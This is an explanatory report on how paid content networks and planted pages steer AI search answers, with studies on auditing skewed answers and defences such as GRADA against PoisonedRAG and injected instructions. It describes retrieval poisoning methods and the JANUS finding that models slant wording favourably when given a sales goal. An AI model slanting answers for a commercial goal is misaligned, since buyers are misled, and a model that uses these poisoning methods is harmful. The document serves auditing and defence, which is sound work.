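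Such accounts write mainly for search engines. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, listicles, which are articles that rank or recommend several products, rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025. Of the listicle titles from 2026, 63% advertise a numbered ranking, 51% include the year and half contain the keyword a buyer would type. These features help a title match buyers' queries.

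The accounts publish in campaigns. A bicycle maker that the paper calls Client 2 appeared in 1,185 placements by 188 accounts between June 2024 and September 2026, under 716 different titles. Many described five road-bike brands as "one king and four queens", with Client 2 as the king.

### How much of what engines cite

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues put nine buyers' questions to nine engines, usually three times each, and traced the pages behind the answers. Agencies copy articles to sites that the researchers hadn't searched, so the researchers counted the network's pages at three levels of strictness. The percentages below cover the 1,580 different pages they could open.

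| Level | A cited page counts if | All nine engines | Wenxin | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | a network account wrote it | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Extended | it meets the strict test, closely matches the title of a network article for the same client, or has a network account in its byline | 7.2% | 22% | 0% |
| Broad | it meets the extended test or names the client anywhere | 20% | 38% | 16% |

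The broad figure includes honest journalism about a client, so it is an upper limit. The strict figure misses copies on other sites, but it also wrongly includes a few pages from genuine news outlets. Without those pages, it falls to 3.9%.

All nine engines cited the network by the broad count, but ChatGPT cited no page that either narrower test could connect to it. By the paper's percentages, Wenxin, Baidu's engine, cited about 60 of the roughly 71 pages in the strict count, and the strict share for the other eight engines together was about 1%. Wenxin took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, Baidu's platform. The other engines mostly reached the network's articles through copies elsewhere.

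The ChatGPT and Gemini results come from old models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers used through APIs. They couldn't test Doubao because it blocks access from outside mainland China.

### Whether the clients get recommended

A citation is worth little to a client unless the answer mentions its product. In a second test, Tang and colleagues chose 14 niche clients with long campaigns and wrote one buyer's question for each client's category. They asked eight engines each question three times and checked whether the answers mentioned the client and, as a control, a leading brand in the same category with no tie to the network. The clients appeared in 52% of the 334 answers and the leading brands in 68%.

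The size of the gap is uncertain, though the result seems impressive for obscure brands. Answers to the same question tend to be similar, so the comparison depends more on the number of questions (14) than on the number of answers (334). Allowing for this, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 37 points in the leaders' favour to 7 points in the clients'. Results also varied widely by category, with at least 79% of answers naming the client in five categories, including exam courses, and at most 17% doing so in four others, including cat food.

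Tang and colleagues write in their abstract that they demonstrate the "effectiveness" of placements, but in the body of the paper they rightly claim only associations. Comparing a client with a category leader can't show how often answers would have named the client if it had never paid. For that, the researchers would have needed similar brands without campaigns. They also based the wording of their questions on the placements' titles, which probably helped the clients.

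Clients with more placements also didn't appear in more answers. Across the 14 clients, the correlation was −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few cases. In a separate probe of 40 other clients, it was almost exactly zero. Placements could still help, because every one of these clients had some. The first few could produce the whole effect, or brands that rarely appear in answers could be the ones that buy the most.

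In the first test, 59% of answers named the client when at least one cited page did, compared with 15% when none did. Placements could explain the difference, but so could the client's fame, since a well-known brand tends to appear both on web pages and in the generator's training data. An agency could separate the two effects by starting campaigns a few months late for a randomly chosen half of its new clients.

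The tenth question in the first test was which GEO agencies are good. Of the 25 answers, 21 recommended at least one agency that the network promotes.

### True, unverifiable and false claims

Tang and colleagues didn't fact-check the placements, so their percentages don't separate true content from content that is false or can't be checked. Most of the examples they print can't be checked. One cited page ranks a supplement brand first, with a "lung-clearing effect 87% ahead", but doesn't state what it is ahead of or who measured it. Another example calls a bicycle brand "king", which is an opinion.

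Other claims could be checked, but the paper doesn't report checking them. A Bilibili title calls a skin product the only state-certified spot remover, which could be checked against a register. A page about liver pills tells patients to pick a brand with clear clinical data, "such as" the client's. The advice is sound, and any harm would come from naming the client's brand as an example. The only clearly false articles are the two about the company that the researchers invented.

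Of 25 answers about whether a stock-advisory client of the network was reliable, 19 mentioned that a regulator had penalised it, though a fifth of the answers also cited a network article defending the client. As with Bailyn's client and China, independent pages seem to limit what an agency can do.

The bicycle claim shows how repetition can make these categories hard to distinguish. The placements present "one king and four queens" as a traditional hierarchy, and the phrase appears in 254 Bilibili titles by 107 accounts. After this repetition, a generator is accurate when it reports that many articles call the brand king. Wenxin repeated the hierarchy in two of three runs. In one, it cited a network article and a page on the car site PCauto that share a 2,630-character passage, so a reader who checked both would have seen what looked like two sources agreeing. Google's AI Overviews did better,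 naming an established rival as king and attributing Client 2's title to commercial promotion.

### Lists that put their publisher first

ErgoChair could also publish a listicle under its own name. A self-ranking listicle compares a firm's product with those of real competitors and places the firm's own at the top. Suppose honest testers would give three chairs these marks out of ten:

| Chair | Lumbar support | Frame warranty | Seat after a year | Average of the first two | Average of all three |
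|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ErgoChair | 9 | 10 | 3 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| Rival A | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Rival B | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8.0 | 8.3 |

A page titled "The best office chairs for back support and warranty" ranks ErgoChair first, and every score on the page is accurate. If the page also scored the seat, ErgoChair would rank last. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct, because "best" is a judgment and the publisher is entitled to choose the criteria. The accurate scores for rival chairs even make the page look fair.

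An AI-written answer may repeat a list's ranking without making clear who drew up the list. When an agency publishes the list through an account that resembles a news outlet, even someone who opens the page gets no warning that an agency is behind it.

It is hard to find good figures on how often AI search engines cite lists in which a company ranks itself first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain recalls a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best of something, cited such a list in about 44% of cases. He doesn't name the study, so its method and sponsor are unknown, and many studies in this field come from firms that sell generative engine optimization.

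Tang and colleagues offer independent evidence on listicles in general. Among the cited pages, 86% of those that met their broad test had listicle titles, as did 49% of the rest. By those figures, more than half of all cited pages were listicles. But the questions asked for recommendations, which naturally leads to pages of recommendations, and the researchers didn't count how many lists ranked their own publisher first.

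### Can such content help buyers?

Chenxi Liao of the Chinese University of Hong Kong and two co-authors argue that it sometimes can, according to *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?*, CUHK Business School's summary of their study. They analyse synthetic content, their term for favourable mentions that a firm writes for engines to pick up. One of their examples is a covert "top 10" list that favours the firm's own product.

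In the model, a firm sells a product of high or low quality. Good products attract genuine reviews, but poor ones get few, so their makers have to supply synthetic praise. The engine can't tell genuine text from synthetic and recommends any product with enough support. Buyers then investigate, and if they discover synthetic content, they think less of the product, whatever its real quality.

When the worst products on the market are very bad, allowing synthetic content hurts buyers, and good firms that use it risk being taken for bad ones. When the weaker products are only mediocre, synthetic content can help buyers discover good products that few people have reviewed, so a complete ban might leave buyers worse off.

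These results follow from the model's assumptions, not from data on real purchases. In the model, buyers protect themselves largely by investigating on their own. That would help Alice little, because she could try the chair in a shop for an hour and learn nothing about the foam. If she looked for reviews instead, she might find the same articles that had influenced the engine's answer.

### Planting things that don't exist

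On 15 March 2026, China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme showed a paid service that made major AI search engines recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category. According to Tang and colleagues' description of the broadcast, this took days, and the programme showed ranked lists as its example. China's internet regulator later named malicious generative engine optimization (GEO) marketing as a form of data poisoning.

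The share of the network's main Bilibili placements with ranking titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% the following September, while the share with titles that ask a buyer's question rose from 14% to 22%. In early September the bicycle campaign switched mainly to "corrections", which warned readers that rankings and AI answers were misleading and then gave the client's "real" standing. The number of accounts publishing placements each month didn't fall after the broadcast. Tang and colleagues conclude that engines and platforms should look for coordinated accounts rather than suspicious articles.

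Without using an agency, Germain published a ranking of the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs on his own little-visited website. He put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating his claim. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that almost nobody searches for this topic, which made it easy to dominate. Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* tried to displace him with an article about a later contest, but failed. Germain thinks his page had an advantage by then because other pages had repeated the claim, including his own BBC article explaining that it was false.

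People in the industry have run similar tests. Lily Ray, the SEO consultant who tipped Germain off, recounts in Search Engine Journal that she invented a Google update and AI Overviews presented it as fact within a day. Ahrefs, which sells SEO software, made up a paperweight company and spread conflicting stories about it. PPC Land reports that almost all of the eight AI platforms Ahrefs tested used the stories, even though the company's official FAQ denied them. Ahrefs had made up the FAQ too, so it is debatable which version an engine should have preferred.

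In a more systematic experiment, Liu and colleagues first recorded which sites ten engines cited for 120 questions. For each engine, they then chose the most-cited site on which they could publish, giving nine platforms in all. In April 2026 they posted one article per platform on each of three topics, and queried the engines daily for a week. The topics were an invented piece of engineering called the Cactus Gravity Protocol, the opinion that AI will replace junior programmers within five years, and an invented keyboard. Every article contained made-up names or figures, called markers, that the researchers could recognise in an answer. The last two columns of the table count only answers from the day an engine first cited a post on that topic.

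| Topic | Engines that cited a post | Answers that cited a post | Answers that repeated a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion on a real debate | 3 of 10 | 19% | 4% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36% | 5% |

Across the whole week and all three topics, the shares were much lower, with 17.5% of answers citing a post and 7.5% repeating a marker. DeepSeek cited none of the posts. Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the posts on the invented concept but repeated none of the markers. The researchers then tried ten more invented topics, and nine appeared in at least one engine's answers. The tenth, a scented storage box, appeared in no engine's answers, apparently because engines misread its name.

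The choice of platform made a large difference. For each of five obscure travel destinations, Liu and colleagues put one article on a site that engines often cited and a matched article on a site that they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared earlier every time. In one case, the researchers increased the number of posts on a self-hosted WordPress site to 40, and no engine cited any of them within a week. Germain's personal site did far better, perhaps because his topic had no competition. The WordPress posts were about a real place and competed with an article on a better-placed site.

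Posting more articles on an often-cited site was associated with more citations. One article on Sohu, a Chinese portal, led to 24 citations across the ten engines, while 20 articles led to 128. The single article and the set of 20 were about different invented topics, so the comparison is rough. Volume may have mattered here but not in Tang and colleagues' data because nobody else was writing about the invented topics, whereas a cat-food brand competes with other pages about cat food.

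After the researchers deleted the articles on the three original topics, Doubao kept citing the ones about the Cactus Gravity Protocol for at least four more days.

### What the companies replied

Germain says that Google and OpenAI told him they knew of the problem and were working on it. OpenAI told Mims that it takes steps to detect and disrupt low-credibility sources. Google pointed to its long experience defending its ranking systems against tricks such as keyword stuffing. Liu and colleagues sent their findings to all ten operators. They report that six acknowledged the findings as useful for future improvements: the operators of Doubao, Qwen, Kimi, ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI search.

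Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers (Southern, 2026, *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*). Asked about listicles in October, Google's John Mueller said that the company's systems would eventually catch up (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). Neither response deals with accurate pages that leave something out.

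### What carries over to true content

The broadcast, Germain's page and the Cactus Gravity Protocol all show that an outsider can get new text into AI answers within days, without access to the engine. The engines repeated claims about a contest and an engineering method that don't exist, so any checks they made didn't depend on the claims being true. An accurate page on the same platform should therefore get in at least as easily.

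These tests don't show how much a true page would influence an answer, because an article on an invented topic doesn't have to compete with other pages as one about office chairs does. Competition may also explain Liu and colleagues' weaker results on the programming debate, though the topics differed in other ways too. Like the rewriting experiments, these tests measured whether a claim appeared in an answer, so they can't show the effect of an omission.

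Researchers plant invented content largely because they can trace it. If ErgoChair publishes its ten-year warranty and an answer mentions the warranty, the generator could have taken it from any of a dozen pages. A true but previously unpublished fact would be traceable too. ErgoChair could measure how much weight its frame bears, post the result on only one platform, and see which engines repeat the number.

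## Detecting a skewed answer whose every sentence is true

Tracing a number in an answer back to ErgoChair's page doesn't show whether the answer is skewed. The usual quality checks don't either, because they test whether evidence supports each sentence in the answer.

### Full marks for Alice's answer

Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang proposed two of the standard checks in 2023. Citation recall is the share of an answer's verifiable statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Faithfulness, the third common check, can be scored as the share of statements that the retrieved pages support, whether or not the answer cites those pages.

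Alice's answer contains four statements, each with one citation:

| Statement | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The chair has adjustable lumbar support | ErgoChair's page | Yes |
| The frame has a ten-year warranty | ErgoChair's page | Yes |
| One reviewer found it comfortable through long working days | First review | Yes |
| So did another reviewer | Second review | Yes |

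Citation recall, citation precision and faithfulness are all 4/4. If the generator had learned about the foam in training and added a warning, with no retrieved page to cite for it, Alice would have a better answer, but the answer's citation recall and faithfulness would both fall to 4/5. An operator who tuned an engine only to maximize these scores would discourage such warnings.

The checks are still worth running, because many real answers fail them. Martinez reports that the 2023 study of Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat found citation recall of 51.5% and citation precision of 74.5%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports an automated check of 12,175 cited statements from Google's AI Overviews on medical questions. The checker judged that the cited text supported only 47.1% of them. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting those as unsupported, as citation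 recall does, lowers the supported share to about a third.

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports much better results for the same product. By Martinez's account, it found insufficient support for about 11% of 98,020 claims. The two studies used different questions and checkers. The second also split sentences into their smallest factual claims, so a sentence with one unsupported detail out of four would count as one-quarter unsupported instead of entirely unsupported.

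Its instructions for extracting claims also show why such checks miss omissions. A language model had to list only claims that the overview's text supported, so the list could not include any fact the overview left out.

### Coverage and balance

A checker can find omissions by starting from the question instead. Martinez describes a method by Xie and colleagues that breaks a complex question into sub-questions and scores an answer by the share of them it addresses. For Alice, the sub-questions might cover back support, comfort over a full day, how long the frame lasts, how long the seat lasts, and price. Her answer addresses three of the five, or 60%, and the checker can see from the list that how long the seat lasts is among the missing items.

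The weakness is that the score depends on how someone writes the list. If the list had combined the frame and the seat under "durability", the frame warranty would have counted as an answer, the score would have risen to 3/4, and the check would have missed the omission.

A second approach measures the balance between favourable and unfavourable content. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a simple version for debate questions. They had a language model label each statement as for, against or neutral, and counted an answer as one-sided unless it had at least one statement on each side. Even "deep research" products, which search at length and write long reports, often gave one-sided answers. The rate was 54.7% for GPT-5's version and 94.8% for Copilot's.

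An answer can pass this test by mentioning only a trivial drawback, such as a small choice of colours. The test can also penalize a good answer, because on some questions nearly all the evidence favours one side.

A better standard is the balance of the available evidence. This requires a reference pool, a collection of evidence that the auditor treats as representative, with each item labelled as favourable or not:

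$$\text{skew} = \frac{\text{favourable items in the answer}}{\text{all items in the answer}} - \frac{\text{favourable items in the pool}}{\text{all items in the pool}}$$

In the thirty-test example, all five tests in the answer were favourable, compared with ten of the thirty in the pool, so the skew is 1.00 − 0.33 = 0.67. One answer is weak evidence because an engine that picked five of the thirty tests at random would still show a favourable majority about 19% of the time. The auditor therefore needs the average over many answers. The formula also gives every item the same weight, but one report that the seat goes flat may matter more to a buyer than three favourable remarks about the armrests.

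### Who chooses the pool

The thirty tests make a convenient pool because they are independent and there are no others. The web has no such boundary, so if the pool is every page about the chair, a seller can change the pool as well as the answer being compared with it. For example, if ErgoChair's firm adds 20 favourable pages to the thirty test reports, the pool becomes 60% favourable and the skew of the same answer falls from 0.67 to 0.40.

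An auditor could count only independent tests, but would then have to decide which tests are independent and whether a one-week review should count as much as a year of use. A panel of experts could choose the evidence, but it would bring its own views about what matters. On a political question, the choice of the pool of evidence may be what people disagree about. An auditor can at least set the rules before looking at any answers, publish the pool, and report the skew for more than one reasonable pool.

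A boundary is easier to set when an engine draws on a single site. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) put 10,000 questions, three times each, to Reddit Answers, which writes answers from Reddit discussions. They collected the full discussions behind the answers, a total of 14.68 million comments, and compared the comments the engine used with those it left out.

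The engine strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It was more likely to use formal or directive comments than accounts of personal experience, and its answers removed much of the remaining first-person language. The questions were about topics like money, health and relationships, but a similar preference in shopping answers would make a comment like "mine went flat after a year" less likely to appear.

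This pool contains only the discussions that the engine retrieved, so it can reveal skew in the choice of comments but not in the choice of discussions. Reddit users had also voted on the comments already, and popular comments aren't necessarily representative.

### Removing a page and widening the search

An auditor can test whether one page skews an answer by generating the answer many times with that page in the context and many times without it, keeping everything else the same. Martinez recommends this kind of matched comparison for measuring what a source contributes. Suppose that a warning about the foam appears in 2 of 20 answers with ErgoChair's page and in 9 of 20 without it. The difference is 35 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 25. The page probably makes the warning appear less often, but the auditor would need more runs to know by how much.

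The auditor also has to decide whether to leave the removed page's place empty or move the eleventh page up. Leaving it empty isolates the effect of the removed page's text, while moving the eleventh page up also includes the effect of having kept the eleventh page out.

In Alice's case, this test would probably miss the problem. Without ErgoChair's page, her context still has the two one-week reviews, and neither mentions the foam. Removing a page can show what that page adds or crowds out, but not what the whole context lacks. The test can also fail when several pages make the same point, because removing any one of them changes little. The auditor should also remove suspected copies as a group.

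People outside the company usually can't run the test on a live engine, because they can't edit the context and the displayed citations don't reveal all of it, as *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) and *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) both note. An outsider can save the cited pages and give them to the same model as files, but this tests only a reconstruction of the context.

An auditor can find what the context lacks by comparing the answer with one from a wider retrieval. The auditor might collect fifty pages instead of ten, use several engines because their sources overlap little, and add searches that a seller has no reason to write pages for, such as "ErgoChair seat flat after a year". The auditor then lists the facts in this larger set that would matter to a buyer and counts how many the original answer contains. If there are eight and Alice's answer has three, its coverage is 3/8,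 and the auditor can name the five missing facts.

A wider search isn't always fairer, because a retriever that favours sellers may just return more pages from sellers. A search for problems will find complaints about almost any chair, so the auditor should run the same search for rival chairs. As with the other measures, someone must decide which facts matter.

### What readers believe afterwards

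Whether an answer is misleading depends on what readers believe after reading it, so the most direct test is to ask them. An auditor could randomly assign people to read either Alice's answer or the same answer with a sentence about the foam added, and then ask how long they expect the chair to stay comfortable. Suppose each group has 200 people, and 70% of the first group expect it to stay comfortable for five years, compared with 25% of the second. The omission then accounts for a difference of 45 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points.

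Testing whether an extra sentence changes readers' beliefs is slow and expensive, and the wording of the question can spoil the test. Asking "Will the seat go flat?" alerts readers to a problem they might not have considered. A change in belief also doesn't prove that the answer should have included the sentence, since a frightening but trivial fact might change beliefs too. The auditor still needs to know which beliefs the full evidence would justify.

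Language models are cheaper judges, but they are less accurate when they see only one answer. *But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pairs of honest and manipulative answers, where some of the manipulative answers were skewed without containing false information. It measured how often a judge gave the manipulative answer a higher manipulation score than an honest one, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. GPT-4.1 did so about 89% of the time when it saw each answer alone, and about 95% when it could also see a more honest alternative, which the researchers produced by altering the internal activity of the model that had written the answer.

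The extra answer made the weakest judge tested less accurate on this task. People also disagreed considerably about individual answers, with an agreement score of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In AI search, an honest alternative written from Alice's three pages would still not mention the foam, so the judge needs a comparison answer based on better evidence.

### Running an audit

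All these measures need many answers, because AI search varies so much. Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann (2026), in *Don't Measure Once*, ran 32 German-language questions on ChatGPT, Gemini, Google AI Mode and Perplexity on up to 46 days between January and March 2026. The average overlap in sources from one day to the next was 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the subject, on the measure Grossman and colleagues used (shared sources as a fraction of all sources in either list).

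Schulte and colleagues overstate how much the sources change each day when they interpret an overlap of 0.35 as 65% turnover. Two equally long lists with that overlap share about 52% of their sources, so roughly half change.

When the researchers repeated questions within 24 hours, the overlap was about the same, at 0.32 to 0.43. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the engines' randomness rather than from overnight changes to the web or the products. The two sets of figures aren't fully comparable, because the same-day figures exclude answers without citations, while the daily figures count a switch between citing sources and citing none as zero overlap.

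The same-day test also produced the finding that ChatGPT didn't search in 57.8% of runs. Schulte and colleagues counted answers without citations, which don't prove that no search took place. The questions help explain the rate, since some were about definitions, such as the difference between a notebook and a laptop.

Excluding runs without citations can change an audit's result considerably. Suppose that 12 of 20 answers have no citations and ErgoChair's page is cited in four of the other eight. The page is then cited in 50% of answers with citations but only 20% of all answers. Schulte and colleagues had good reason to exclude these runs when comparing lists of sources, but an audit of what users encounter has to include them.

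They recommend at least seven runs per question per day for tracking brands, because the standard error of a brand's mention rate then falls below 0.10. That estimate is too low because they repeatedly drew seven runs from the same set of ten, which makes the samples resemble one another. Without that effect, their figures imply that seven new runs would give a standard error of about 0.14, and that reaching 0.10 would take about 14 runs. It is safer to follow Martinez's advice and keep repeating the measurement until the interval is narrow enough for the decision.

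An auditor who wants to know whether answers about ErgoChair are skewed could proceed as follows:

1. Before collecting any answers, write down the facts that matter to a buyer, the rules for the reference pool, and the size of skew that would count as a problem.
2. Put the question in at least ten different ways. In Schulte and colleagues' test, some questions returned nearly the same sources every time, while others had an overlap below 0.2.
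3. Repeat each version several times in new conversations, with memory features turned off.
4. Spread the runs over two to four weeks, so that one update to an engine doesn't decide the result.
5. Use several engines and report them separately, because an average can hide one badly skewed product.
6. Ask the same questions about comparable chairs with no known campaign. If their answers also omit the life of the seat, the omission probably isn't ErgoChair's doing.
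7. Save every answer with its date, location, product version and citations, and keep the runs without citations in the totals.
8. Calculate the margin of error from the number of different questions as well as the number of answers.

Ten wordings, five repetitions, four engines and six dates make 1,200 answers for one chair, or 2,400 with one comparison product. Few auditors could read them all, so a language model would probably do much of the labelling, and people would have to check a sample. In *DeepTRACE*, the model's judgments of whether a source supported a statement correlated with human judgments at only 0.62.

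Small differences in the results may mean nothing. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sampled three engines daily for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals, and found that many apparent differences in how often they cited particular websites were within the margin of error. Wen and colleagues call for outside audits of commercial influence on answers, which would face the same problem.

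### When the generator adds the skew

An audit of finished answers can show that they are skewed without showing where the skew arose. To measure the generator's contribution, a researcher has to control the generator's input. Giannouris and colleagues did this with JANUS, a set of 160 invented decisions, such as whether a family should choose a certain insurance plan. Each decision comes with three favourable and three adverse facts, which the model must treat as true. The model summarizes the same facts, in the same order, twice: once under neutral instructions and once as an employee of an organisation with a goal, such as increasing enrolment.

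The researchers compared the two summaries in five ways: which facts they included, how much text each side got, which facts came first, whether numbers survived, and how favourable the wording was. For the first, they used

$$\text{selection} = \frac{\text{favourable facts included}}{3} - \frac{\text{adverse facts included}}{3},$$

and subtracted the neutral summary's score from that of the summary with a goal.

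The goal barely changed which facts appeared. Across 12 model configurations, the share of adverse facts that the summaries included fell from 99.6% to 98.5%. Order and wording changed more. Three favourable and three adverse facts can be matched in nine favourable-adverse pairs, and the goal put the favourable fact first in about one more of those pairs. The wording became significantly more favourable in all 12 configurations. In the insurance example, an annual maximum of $8,900 became "just $8,900", and a refusal to cover most out-of-network care became an "emergency safety net".

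A check that only counts facts would therefore miss most of this distortion, but human readers noticed some of it. Two annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries with the full set of facts and chose the summary, if either, that gave a better impression than the facts warranted. They chose the summary with a goal in 56% of judgments on the 25 pairs with the highest distortion scores and 14% on the 25 with the lowest.

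The researchers also told two small models not to introduce framing bias or leave out facts, while keeping the goal. This reduced the shift in wording by almost two thirds.

JANUS measures the effect of a goal, so it can't detect a slant that a model has under both sets of instructions. A small language model also scored the wording and agreed with a human check on 79 of 100 judgments. In ordinary AI search, ErgoChair can't instruct the generator to sell chairs, so the experiment is closer to a product whose operator wants to increase sales.

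### When the context misleads the generator

JANUS varies the instructions while keeping the context balanced. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (Zeng, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tests the reverse, where the model has a neutral task but may read misleading pages. Its benchmark, RAGuard, contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates, all rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact, and 16,331 related Reddit documents. Models had to judge each claim true or false, and were warned in the instructions that the documents might be irrelevant or wrong.

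The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for four of the eight models. Guessing would score about 50%.

| What the model read | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3 | 74.5 | 70.0 | 63.7 |
| One retrieved document | 64.8 | 70.1 | 66.9 | 62.8 |
| Five retrieved documents | 65.9 | 68.6 | 57.8 | 63.1 |
| Only documents labelled misleading | 46.0 | 36.0 | 38.3 | 33.4 |

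All eight models did worse with retrieved documents than without them. Retrieving five documents instead of one raised the share of claims with at least one misleading document from 21.3% to 44.8%, so wider retrieval may not be the better standard.

The last row is partly circular, because Zeng and colleagues labelled a document as misleading if GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict after reading only that document. It is therefore unsurprising that these documents misled GPT-4o. They also misled models from other companies, which is more informative. In a small comparison of 64 cases, two people with little political knowledge did better with the documents than without them, and two experts did about equally well either way.

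RAGuard doesn't separate selective truth from falsehood. Its documents mix accurate posts, slanted opinions and misinformation, and each document's label depends on how a model responds to it, not on whether it is true. In one example that does resemble Alice's problem, a model rejected a true claim about 2010 after reading a post about the start of the Covid pandemic. That post could be accurate and still be irrelevant to a claim about 2010.

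### Separating the two

With access to the context, an auditor can measure the skew in two steps. Return to the thirty tests, and suppose the retriever passes on ten reports, eight of them favourable. The generator then mentions five, all favourable. The total skew divides into

$$\underbrace{1.00 - 0.33}_{\text{answer against pool}} = \underbrace{(0.80 - 0.33)}_{\text{context against pool}} + \underbrace{(1.00 - 0.80)}_{\text{answer against context}},$$

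or 0.67 = 0.47 + 0.20. Most of the skew was already in the context. The generator's part could be chance in a single answer, since five reports picked at random from those ten would all be favourable 22% of the time. If the difference persists over many runs with the same context, the generator is adding a slant. These figures locate the skew, but they don't settle how to divide responsibility for it.

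The auditor can then change the context and check whether the answer changes. For Alice's question, that means adding a page that reports the foam problem and generating the answer 20 more times. If the warning appears in 18 of them, the earlier answers left it out because it wasn't in the context. If it appears in only two, the generator is omitting evidence that is in its context, and the auditor can repeat the test with the page in a different position or with neutral instructions to find out why.

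A summary's content can match its context while its wording slants it, as in JANUS, so the auditor should also compare its order and wording with those of a neutral summary of the same pages. An outsider can run a rough version of these checks with saved pages and a public model, but only the operator can run them with the context that Alice's engine used and the instructions that its generator received.

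## Technical countermeasures and their costs

Researchers have tested defences for both the retriever and the generator, mostly against pages that contain a false answer or a hidden command. ErgoChair's page has neither, so a defence that does well in those tests may do nothing about the missing foam, and some could make the answer worse.

### Spam filters and copies

Spam filters detect signs of how a page was made, such as hidden text, stuffed keywords or masses of pages that differ by a word. They can stop a careless campaign even if every page in it is true, but a single accurate product page has none of these signs.

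Removing near-copies also works whether or not the content is true. An engine can split each page into overlapping strings of, say, five words and measure what share two pages have in common. If it keeps only one page from each group of near-copies, a seller with five copies gets one place in the context. When only four independent pages compare ErgoChair with a small rival, this cuts the seller's share from five of nine pages to one of five.

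However, a language model can reword a page until hardly any five words in a row match. The engine could compare meanings instead, but if two people each used the chair for a year and found the seat flat, their pages would have nearly the same meaning, and the engine might discard the second test as a copy of the first.

### Pages that agree and pages that differ

An attacker writes a planted passage to resemble the question, and it usually has less in common with the genuine pages that answer it. Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, report an average similarity of about 0.82 among genuine pages and 0.35 between planted and genuine ones. Their reranker uses this difference by linking each pair of candidate pages *i* and *j* with a weight:

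$$w_{ij} = \max\big(\text{sim}(i,j) - \alpha\,[\text{sim}(i,q) + \text{sim}(j,q)],\; 0\big)$$

Here *q* is the question, and α (0.4 in the tests) penalizes pages that closely resemble the question. Each page then repeatedly passes its score to the pages it is linked to, in proportion to the weights, much as Google's original PageRank did with hyperlinks. The retriever supplies ten candidates, and the five with the highest final scores go to the generator.

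Zheng and colleagues planted one passage per question and tested four attacks on five language models, with 100 questions from each of three collections. The table shows GPT-3.5-Turbo's results for the PoisonedRAG attack, which succeeds if the answer contains the attacker's false claim.

| Questions | Attacks that succeed, no defence | With GRADA | Correct answers when nobody attacks, no defence | With GRADA |
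|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 55.7% | 3.0% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| MS MARCO | 46.5% | 8.5% | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| HotpotQA | 59.0% | 10.0% | 64.3% | 50.0% |

Ordinary rerankers hardly helped because they favor passages similar to the question, and the attacker had optimized for that similarity. GRADA did worst on HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to combine facts from several pages. There it lowered accuracy by 14 points even without an attack, and a second attack, which injects instructions, still succeeded 27% of the time. Zheng and colleagues warn that the method becomes less effective once planted pages are in the majority. They planted only one passage because the original attack's five had filled the whole context and succeeded every time.

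ErgoChair's page would probably do well under this defence, because a truthful page about lumbar support and comfort reads much like the other reviews. The year-long test stands out more. Suppose two typical reviews have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.7 to the question. The link between them is 0.8 − 0.4 × 1.4, or 0.24. If the year-long test has a similarity of 0.5 to each review and 0.4 to the question, its link to each review is 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.1, or 0.06. It would probably be among the five pages that GRADA drops.

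A diversity rule has the opposite effect. One common rule, maximal marginal relevance, fills the context one page at a time, each time choosing the page with the highest value of

$$\lambda \times \text{relevance} - (1-\lambda) \times \text{similarity to the closest page already chosen}.$$

With λ at 0.7, another favourable review with a relevance of 0.8 and a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.29. The year-long test, with a relevance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.3, scores 0.33 and gets the place. But a page with an invented story is also unlike the others, and the engine can't distinguish the only honest test from the only false one by comparing texts.

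### How much room each side gets

Pages that cover different topics can all recommend the chair, so an engine might reserve places for each side instead. In the thirty-test example, ten tests favour the product and twenty don't. A reader who sees all thirty puts the probability that it is good at about 0.001. Suppose each test has its own page, the engine shows ten of these pages, and the reader treats them as ten independent tests. The last column shows what happens after a seller publishes 20 more pages, each a truthful, reworded account of one of the favourable tests.

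| Rule for the ten places | Reader's probability before | After the seller's 20 pages |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, and favourable pages rank highest | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Five for each side | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| In proportion to the pages available | 0.06 | 0.80 |

The even split creates false balance because it presents the matter as open when the evidence has settled it, but nobody can shift the split by publishing more. The proportional rule matches the evidence much more closely until someone floods the web with pages. Which rule is safer therefore depends on how much the operator expects interested parties to publish, and for commercial questions that is a lot.

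Reserving places by topic would help Alice more than either rule. An engine could keep one place for evidence about how long the seat lasts without having to decide what that evidence shows. But someone would still have to think of adding the seat to the list of topics.

### Reputation

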